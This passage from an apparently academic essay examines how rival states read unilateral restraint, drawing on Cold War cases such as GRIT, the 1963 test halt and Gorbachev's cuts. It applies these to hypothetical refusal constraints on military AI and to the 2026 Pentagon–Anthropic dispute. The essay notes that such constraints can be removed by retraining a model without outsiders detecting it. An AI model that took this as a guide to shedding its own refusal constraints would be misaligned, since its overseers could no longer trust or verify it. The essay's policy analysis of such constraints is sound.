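Each game had the same two rounds and a new partner, so no player grew stronger at another's expense. The games with a first-round weight of 0.2 come closest to a power shift, because an aggressor gives up little by cooperating in the first round and can win five times as much in the second. Cooperation was the weakest evidence of a player's type in those games. But the other player could still defend itself as easily in the second round as in the first. If AI gave A a decisive strategic advantage, B would have no such protection, and A's early restraint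 would deserve even less trust than cooperation did in those games.

The laboratory computer also never reported cooperation that had not happened. B would have to rely on inspectors who pass some fake constraints, so a constraint should change B's mind less than an equally costly move changed the students' minds.

Yoder and Haynes's players chose between abstract moves, with no mention of weapons or AI. A more direct test could put teams of officials in charge of two rival states and vary what one team learns about the other's military AI. Some teams would learn that the AI has an inspected constraint, others that the rival has only promised one, and others neither. The spiral model predicts that peaceful teams will arm least when the rival's constraint has been inspected, while the deterrence model predicts that ambitious teams will attack most in that same condition. The experimenters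 would therefore have to assign each team its aims, as Yoder and Haynes did, or the two effects could cancel out in the average.

Such a test would need about 360 games with the constraint and 360 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting, at the usual significance level, a drop from 40 percent to 30 in the share of teams that attack. Students can play that many games in a few weeks, but senior officials are unlikely to have the time.

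## Unilateral restraint in the Cold War and how rivals read it

During the Cold War, senior officials often had to decide what a rival's restraint meant. Both superpowers sometimes held back a weapon, or gave one up, without waiting for the other to do the same. Most of the evidence on how rivals read such moves comes from Washington. Walsh (2007), in *Do States Play Signaling Games?*, notes that scholars have much less detailed information about how Soviet leaders made decisions as the Cold War ended.

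### Osgood's rules

The psychologist Charles Osgood thought that an arms race could run in reverse, because each superpower copied the other's threats so promptly that it might copy peaceful moves too. According to *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), a student newspaper's report of his talk to a student group, he said this had already happened in early 1961, when the Soviet Union released the crew of an American RB-47 reconnaissance plane, John F. Kennedy repeated that U-2 spy flights were over, and editorials in both countries changed markedly. Osgood also suggested that the United States make its early warning system work in both directions to show that it did not intend to strike first, which is the same purpose an anti-aggression constraint has.

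Osgood set out the full plan, which he called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction (GRIT), in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). Its main rules, arranged here in the order a state would apply them, were:

1. Keep the power to retaliate. No step may leave the state unable to answer a nuclear attack or resist a conventional one.
2. Begin with small risks, and take larger ones only as the rival reciprocates.
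3. Vary the steps between fields such as science, trade and arms, so that the rival can't predict the next one.
4. Announce each step in advance as part of a policy of reducing tension, and invite the rival to respond in some form.
5. Carry out the step on schedule, in a way the rival can verify.
6. Continue for a considerable time, even if the rival does not respond at once or causes trouble elsewhere.

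Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, quotes several of these rules, as well as one requiring the state to be sincere because rivals and allies would soon notice if it were not. Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, notes that a version of the rules that Osgood published in 1980 put much more emphasis on protecting the state if its rival defected.

The first rule separates GRIT from the pacifism that laboratory players exploited, and the second anticipates Kydd's advice to start small. Matthew Bunn wrote in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that a step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the state, yet large enough to convince the rival that something has really changed. But an aggressor can also take a small, reversible step. Nicholas Wheeler, cited by Bidgood, objects that GRIT does not ensure that a state that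 behaves well over small matters will do so when the stakes and the temptation are greater.

### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. "We will not be the first to resume," he said, as quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech. He gave up little by making this pledge, because American scientists had finished a long series of atmospheric tests the previous autumn and could continue testing underground. The Soviet Union could check the pledge from abroad, because an explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that other countries can detect.

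Nikita Khrushchev responded five days later by ordering a halt to the production of strategic bombers, according to Clinton St. Quarterly. He probably gave up little too, since missiles were replacing bombers. Ten days after the speech, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, as CFR's *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech* recounts, and on 25 July they and Britain agreed on a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

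The treaty left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. When the talks opened on 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew an earlier offer of two or three inspections and refused to allow any, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on that meeting. The American and British negotiators then said they would accept a ban in the other three environments without inspection.

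Both governments knew that an informal halt offered little assurance. They had stopped nuclear testing in 1958 without a treaty, but at the end of August 1961 Moscow announced that it would resume, and exploded a bomb about two days later. It had clearly prepared for the test while the halt was still in force.

It is harder to tell how far Khrushchev changed his mind about Kennedy. He told Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, that the June speech was the greatest by any American president since Roosevelt, but he said so after the negotiators had finished the treaty. According to *Harriman Nuclear Test Ban Received in Moscow With Real Rejoicing*, Harriman thought Khrushchev also wanted to show the Chinese communists that coexistence with the West brought results.

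Kriesberg (1984), in *Social theory and the de-escalation of international conflict*, used data that rate governments' actions towards each other as cooperative or conflictual. American actions towards the Soviet Union were cooperative on balance in 1963 and 1964. Moscow made some friendly replies, but its actions towards the United States did not become cooperative on balance until 1972.

Scholars often cite 1963 as a success for GRIT, although Kennedy may not have been following it. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew Osgood's book, and Bidgood found a copy listed in his papers, apparently sent by a man in Ann Arbor. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said he had not heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

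The thaw had stalled by autumn 1963. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, blamed West German objections, the approaching American election and hopes that were rising too fast. The Soviet Union had also begun to offer initiatives, so Washington had to reciprocate or let relations worsen. Critics of an anti-aggression constraint expect a rival to exploit it, but American officials had the opposite problem because the Soviet Union responded faster than American allies and voters would accept.

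### The moratorium Washington did not join

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. That summer he announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. He extended the halt several times, while the United States carried out more than twenty tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, after almost nineteen months.

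The moratorium followed several of Osgood's rules. Gorbachev announced it publicly, invited a response and kept to it for a long time without one. But the Soviet Union gave up little at first. Reagan administration officials pointed out that it had just completed a busy round of tests, and they dismissed the offer as propaganda. The sacrifice then grew, because each American test gave US weapons designers data that Soviet designers had to do without. According to Walsh, Kydd found that Soviet proposals in 1985 to stop testing and missile deployments, which were neither costly nor risky, had little effect on American beliefs about Soviet motives.

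Seismometers outside the Soviet Union could already detect all but small underground explosions. In July 1986 the Soviet government made the moratorium easier to check by letting scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, install instruments near its main test site in Kazakhstan.

The Reagan administration's main objection was that it wanted to test new warheads and make sure that old ones still worked. Better verification could not have removed that objection, because the administration had reason to refuse even if it trusted Gorbachev. Walsh explains that costly signals can bring officials' beliefs about a rival closer together, but they don't change who gains and who loses from a new policy.

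Walsh found the same pattern in 1989. By then the Bush administration largely believed that Soviet change was real and worked hard to make NATO less threatening to Moscow. Yet it offered Poland aid that Bush later called "embarrassingly meager", mainly because of the American budget deficit. Similarly, if A installs its constraint and B keeps building military AI, B may still believe A but want the AI for use against C.

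### Missiles, Afghanistan and tanks

Gorbachev later gave up more. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed on 8 December 1987, he accepted the "zero option" that Reagan had proposed in 1981 and Moscow had rejected. Both countries gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each country's inspectors watched the other destroy its missiles and monitored the gates of one of its plants for years.

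The Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan began on 15 May 1988 and ended on 15 February 1989. Outsiders could easily confirm that about 100,000 troops had left, but what this revealed about Soviet aims was less clear. The war had killed around 15,000 Soviet soldiers without producing a victory, and even an aggressor might abandon a war it could not win.

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 people, about a tenth, within two years. The cuts would remove 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft from Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with assault-landing troops and units trained to force river crossings. An army needs such units much more to advance than to defend, so withdrawing them made the Soviet posture look more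 defensive as well as smaller.

### Why Washington came to believe Gorbachev

Walsh reports that Kydd looked at newspaper editorials and the views of commentators, politicians and the president. Trust in Moscow rose among both liberals and conservatives after it accepted the zero option, withdrew from Afghanistan, cut troops, and accepted the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe. Kydd's explanation is that these moves were too costly for an expansionist Soviet Union to make.

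But American trust had begun to rise before the INF Treaty. In December 1986 Gorbachev released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile, and he later let many more Soviet Jews emigrate. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, recalled that Sakharov's release had impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest sceptics. Releasing him did not make the Soviet Union easier to attack, so Gorbachev could do it while trust was still low.

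The size of the sacrifice does not explain American reactions very well either. In 1956 Moscow announced a cut of 1.2 million troops, more than twice the figure in Gorbachev's speech. John Foster Dulles, then secretary of state, said he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs. Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, examined nine cases of Soviet reassurance and concluded that American officials misread the 1956 cut but judged the 1988 one correctly. He argues that they looked for signs that the leader sending the signal was taking a political risk, such as adopting a policy that angered the army. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, left his post as Gorbachev announced the 1988 cuts. By Bowen's argument, A's constraint would be more convincing if A's generals had visibly opposed it and been overruled.

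Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth give economic decline much more weight. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), they argue that Soviet growth was falling behind while the military took up a huge share of output, and that this pushed Moscow towards retreat. If so, even an expansionist leader might have made some of the same cuts to save money.

How much American observers should have learned from the cuts depends on which of the two explanations is right. Suppose an observer had put the chance that the Soviet Union was a security seeker at 0.3, and that a security seeker was certain to make the cuts. If an aggressor had only a 10 percent chance of making them, the observer's estimate should have risen to 0.81. If economic pressure raised the aggressor's chance to 50 percent, the estimate should have risen only to 0.46.

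Economic decline probably made some Soviet retreat likely, though Leonid Brezhnev had also faced slowing growth and had kept building missiles. Decline did not determine what form the retreat took. Gorbachev could have saved money by disbanding units deep inside the Soviet Union and leaving the river-crossing troops in East Germany. Observers could therefore learn more about his aims from which forces he chose to cut than from the fact that he cut them.

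Keren Yarhi-Milo questions whether officials paid attention to such signals. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), she compared how leaders and intelligence agencies judged a rival's intentions in three cases: Britain facing Nazi Germany, and the United States facing the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. Leaders relied heavily on vivid information, especially their own impressions of the other side's leaders. Intelligence agencies concentrated on military capabilities, which they had the staff and methods to measure.

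Reagan met Gorbachev at four summits between November 1985 and June 1988. At the last, in Moscow, six months before Gorbachev announced the troop cuts, Reagan said that his description of the Soviet Union as an evil empire belonged to another era. Caspar Weinberger, his defence secretary until November 1987, had seen many of the same Soviet concessions and remained unconvinced. In January 1989, after the announcement, Brent Scowcroft, the new national security adviser, warned that the Cold War was not over and that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western alliance.

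These examples don't refute Kydd, since the summits took place in the same years as the costly moves and their effects are hard to separate. But they suggest that even a good signal from A could fail to reassure part of B's government. Because the constraint leaves A's capabilities intact, analysts in B who count A's chips and drones would report that A was as dangerous as before, unless they also had evidence about what A's AI refuses to do. B's president might base a decision mainly on a meeting with A's president.

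### China's promise

On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or under any circumstances. It has repeated the promise since. Many foreign analysts discount it because they cannot check that a Chinese leader would keep it in a losing war. In 2020 Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators that he could "drive a truck through" the policy.

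The Soviet precedent gives rivals some reason to doubt no-first-use pledges. Brezhnev pledged in 1982 that the Soviet Union would not use nuclear weapons first, but East German military records that came to light after the Cold War described Warsaw Pact exercises with early nuclear strikes. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993.

Analysts who take China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first more seriously point to its forces. For decades China had a small arsenal and appears to have stored most warheads apart from their missiles, which would have made a surprise first strike difficult. This evidence has weakened. The Pentagon's estimate of the arsenal rose from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 by 2024, and China has built large new fields of missile silos. A larger force makes first use a more realistic option, so outsiders have to rely more on China's word, although the buildup does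 not break the promise and may be meant to survive an American attack.

China has not broken its no-first-use pledge in sixty years, but this is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, because for most of that time China had little to gain from using nuclear weapons first.

### What outsiders can count

The table compares these restraints with an anti-aggression constraint. The entries on reversal are rough judgements.

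| Restraint | What a rival can observe | What reversal takes |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to atmospheric tests | Any test, from its debris | Preparing a test, perhaps in secret |
| Soviet test moratorium | All but small explosions, from seismic waves | Preparing a test, perhaps in secret |
| INF Treaty | The destruction of declared missiles | Years of building new ones |
| Soviet troop cuts | Tanks and divisions leaving | Months of moving or rebuilding forces |
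| China's pledge | Only the forces it applies to | An order |
| Anti-aggression constraint | Refusals during tests | Retraining or replacing a model, perhaps in days |

Counting hardware could miss weapons. In 1990 Washington learned that Moscow had supplied SS-23 missiles, a type covered by the INF Treaty, to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without telling American negotiators. But someone could still find a hidden missile, whereas a retrained model can run on the same computers as the one B tested, so counting hardware would not reveal the change.

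Gorbachev's cuts also protected people who didn't trust him. With 5,000 fewer tanks in Eastern Europe, a surprise attack on West Germany became harder whoever ruled in Moscow. A new leader who wanted the tanks back would have needed months to return them, and satellites would have shown them moving, whereas B would get no such warning if its rival removed the constraints from its AI software.

During the test moratoriums, a state could also prepare in secret to resume testing, but the first explosion would reveal the breach. Unlike an invasion, that explosion would do the rival no immediate harm.

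A could reduce this problem by pairing the AI constraint with a limit on forces that B can count. Suppose a wide river runs along the border and A moves its bridging units 500 kilometres back, as Gorbachev did with his river-crossing troops. A could still retrain its AI in secret, but the new model's invasion plan would be of little use until the bridging units returned, and B could watch for them.

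## Existing commitments on military AI, judged as signals

As of December 2026, no state has publicly adopted an anti-aggression constraint. A government could have installed one in secret, but that would not reassure anyone. Governments have made other promises about military AI, and a rival can judge each by what it limits, what the state would lose by breaking it, whether outsiders can check it and how easily the state can drop it. The last row of the table covers limits that the American company Anthropic placed on the Pentagon's use of its models.

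| Commitment | What it limits | Cost of a breach | What a rival can check | How a state gets out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Design, testing and approval of autonomous weapons | Trouble inside the Pentagon and with Congress | The text, but not the reviews | The Pentagon waives a review or rewrites the text |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Careless or unlawful military use of AI | Criticism from other endorsers | What each state chooses to publish | It stops complying |
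| US-Chinese statement (2024) | Who decides to use nuclear weapons | Embarrassment, if anyone finds out | Almost nothing | A leader changes policy |
| REAIM declaration (2026) | Use without human responsibility, testing or training | Criticism from other endorsers | What each state chooses to share | It stops complying or skips the next declaration |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Nothing yet | None yet | Nothing yet | Any one state can block a binding text |
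| Anthropic's contract terms | Lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans | A contract dispute | Nothing; even Anthropic cannot see the use | The Pentagon changes supplier |

None of these commitments would stop a state from using AI to plan an invasion. The Political Declaration comes closest, because it calls for military AI to comply with international law, which forbids wars of aggression. But the United Nations Charter already bound every endorser to that rule, and the declaration adds no means of enforcing it.

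### The American directive

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before the forces receive them.

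The weapons exempt from the senior review include human-supervised systems that defend a base or ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for the crew to handle. The exemption makes some defensive weapons easier to field than offensive ones, but it depends on the weapon's task, not on who started the war. A gun that shoots down missiles qualifies whether its ship is patrolling A's coast or carrying troops to invade B.

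The directive mostly protects the United States from failures of its own weapons. An aggressor also wants weapons that hit the right target and stop when told to, so it would have nearly as much reason as a security seeker to adopt such a policy. The directive is therefore a pooling signal, from which a rival can learn that the Pentagon is careful but very little about its aims.

The directive is also easy to waive or change. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, and the department can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the department to notify congressional committees within 30 days of a change, so a rewrite would probably become public, though a waiver for a secret weapon might not. The January 2023 text was still in force in February 2026, when OpenAI cited it in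 its agreement with the Pentagon.

### Declarations that both types can sign

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. China and Russia were not among them. Endorsers agree to test their systems, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the riskiest applications, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration isn't legally binding and has no inspectors.

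The drafting history of the US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy shows that a commitment can disappear without anyone breaking it. The February 2023 text included a pledge to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons. The revised version, which the United States published with the first endorsers that November, omitted it. The United States had made the same pledge in a 2022 paper with Britain and France, so its policy had not changed, but a suspicious rival could still have wondered why the declaration no longer included it.

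In May 2024 an American arms control official, Paul Dean, invited China and Russia to match that promise. On 16 November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader gave up much, because even a government that planned to use nuclear threats for conquest would want its leaders, rather than a machine, to decide when to carry them out. The statement can therefore ease B's fear of an accidental war, but it gives B no evidence about whether A would start one on purpose.

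A rival also can't verify the statement, because that would require examining a nuclear state's most secret command systems. The statement doesn't bind later leaders either, and Donald Trump replaced Biden nine weeks after the Lima meeting.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023, have lost support among the strongest states. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's call to action. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the closing document and China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither did, and only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. The signatories accepted 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows.

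The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said at A Coruña that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did. Strictly, a state that would accept limits if its rivals did is in a stag hunt. The refusals in Spain don't show whether the United States and China think they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

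CSET, which examined signalling about military AI and autonomy in a 2023 case study, took a more hopeful view of public commitments. Those it counted as tied hands included votes in multilateral bodies and promises to test AI models. But voters seem reluctant to punish broken assurances to rivals, and the signatories of these declarations have not agreed on any penalty, so the commitments are closer to cheap talk than CSET's label suggests.

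CSET classed large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. Such investments are harder to dismiss as talk, and they would show that a state takes reliability seriously. But they would not distinguish peaceful states from aggressors, because a well-tested model is as useful for invasion as for defence.

### The UN talks

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single party can block a proposal. A group of governmental experts has worked on lethal autonomous weapons for years. According to a UN transcript, it adopted its latest report by consensus on 4 September 2026, in time for the treaty's review conference in November.

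That conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and that states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such a protocol or were open to negotiating one.

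*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the pro-treaty majority replaced "protocol" with "instrument" to win over both countries. At about two in the morning on the final night, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. The experts will now "elaborate" the instrument. Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that states serious about one must look outside the CCW.

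The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate. The new mandate goes slightly further than the previous one, which asked the experts to "consider and formulate" only "a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW, 2025). They now have to draft the instrument itself, though any state can still block it.

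The scope of such an instrument matters more to a rival judging intentions. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft, describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. A state could comply fully with a ban on such weapons and still have an AI plan the invasion of B, as long as soldiers chose the targets.

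A state's position on banning autonomous weapons is weak evidence of whether it is peaceful. A country without such weapons gives up little by voting to prohibit them, and a small country that relies on autonomous drones to hold off a larger neighbour could oppose a ban for defensive reasons. A ban would also be hard to verify, because whether a drone waits for an operator's approval may depend only on its software.

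### How Chinese analysts read American AI

Rivals also draw conclusions from events that nobody intended as signals. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, a board game that Chinese strategists have long compared with war. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese armed forces, reported in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that Chinese military thinkers saw the match as a turning point and a sign that AI could outdo people at the complex analysis and planning that commanders do.

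The AlphaGo match seems to have impressed Chinese officers at least as much as official statements did, even though DeepMind had built the program to play Go and had announced no weapon, and the American government had no part in the match. Kania found that American military programmes also strongly influenced early Chinese thinking about AI in war. These included the "Third Offset", a 2014 plan to preserve American superiority through technologies such as autonomy.

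This fits Jervis's observation that leaders pay most attention to dramatic events. If A wanted B to notice its constraint, a public demonstration in which the system refused an invasion order and then helped repel an attack might work better than a published specification. The demonstration could also backfire, because B's generals might remember mainly how well the system fought.

Kania's evidence has limits. Officers who publish on military theory don't necessarily speak for China's leaders, and they may stress an American threat to win money for their own programmes. Their writing about AlphaGo also concerns a capability, so it can't settle how they would interpret a restraint. Evidence on that question would require an American restraint worth a rival analyst's study.

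CSET warned that signals from companies and governments can reinforce or contradict each other, and that firms may not share the interests of their home state. Chinese observers drew military lessons from AlphaGo, which a company had built. In 2026, a dispute in Washington raised the possibility that limits set by a company might instead reassure a rival.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, now titled Secretary of War, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts.

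The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out both sides' reasons. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the department switch suppliers.

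The Pentagon objected to a supplier restricting it beyond what the law requires. On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later said the company had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call it in real time for an exception to its limits. Michael also argued that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a war, and that it was using the negotiations for publicity.

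The Pentagon has said that it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. So the two sides were arguing mainly over who should set the limits. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made this explicit when he posted that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

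Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March.

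The courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. She noted that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that the government had backed away from its claim about backdoor access. Writing on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a vital technology.

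On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation and found the Pentagon's decision reasonable (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it.

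### Can a supplier's limits show a state's intent?

Even if B had noticed Anthropic's terms in 2025, they would have given it no evidence that the United States would refrain from aggression, because the Pentagon could have used Claude to plan an invasion as long as people controlled the weapons. B also could not have checked whether the Pentagon was following the terms. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see the Pentagon's prompts.

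The Pentagon could also replace the supplier. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement forbids using OpenAI's AI to independently direct autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. The Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove Claude, and Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the department was close to finishing for classified work. A state planning a war of choice could easily wait that long to switch suppliers.

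Training the limits into the model would have made them somewhat stronger, but a supplier can still adjust what its model refuses. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. A supplier could do the same for a military customer. If it won't, the customer can go elsewhere or, as Hegseth threatened, try to compel it.

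Anthropic's refusal was a costly signal about Anthropic itself. The company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which a firm that cared only about sales would have tried to avoid. The Pentagon instead read the refusal as a bid for publicity and for power over military operations. On either reading, B can't learn from the refusal what the American government would do with an unrestricted model.

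The government's own conduct is better evidence of its aims, though still weak. A security seeker could reject a supplier's limits because it wants its elected leaders to command its forces, or because it fears that a model will fail in an emergency. An aggressor would have the same reasons and worse ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of security seekers and 90 percent of aggressors would reject such limits. If B had thought there was a 30 percent chance that A was a security seeker, A's rejection should lower that only to about 28 percent.

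The phrase "any lawful use" gives B little assurance, because the state that wants to invade would also be the one applying the clause. An unprovoked invasion is unlawful under the UN Charter, but governments nearly always describe their wars as lawful. A contract term also can't, by itself, prevent an order from being carried out.

Even if Anthropic won in the full court, the Pentagon would not have to accept anyone's limits because, as Judge Lin wrote, it is free to choose its AI supplier. For B to learn about A's intentions, A's government would have to choose the limit itself and then let B test the models. It could, for example, pass a law requiring every military AI to refuse to plan an unlawful attack.

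Such a law would avoid the objection to a private veto, but not the other worry in the appeals court's opinion, where Judge Gregory Katsas described "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". A's generals would fear that a constrained system might mistake a counter-attack for aggression and stop helping during a battle. They would probably oppose the law for that reason. By Bowen's argument, B should find the law more convincing if A's government publicly overruled them.
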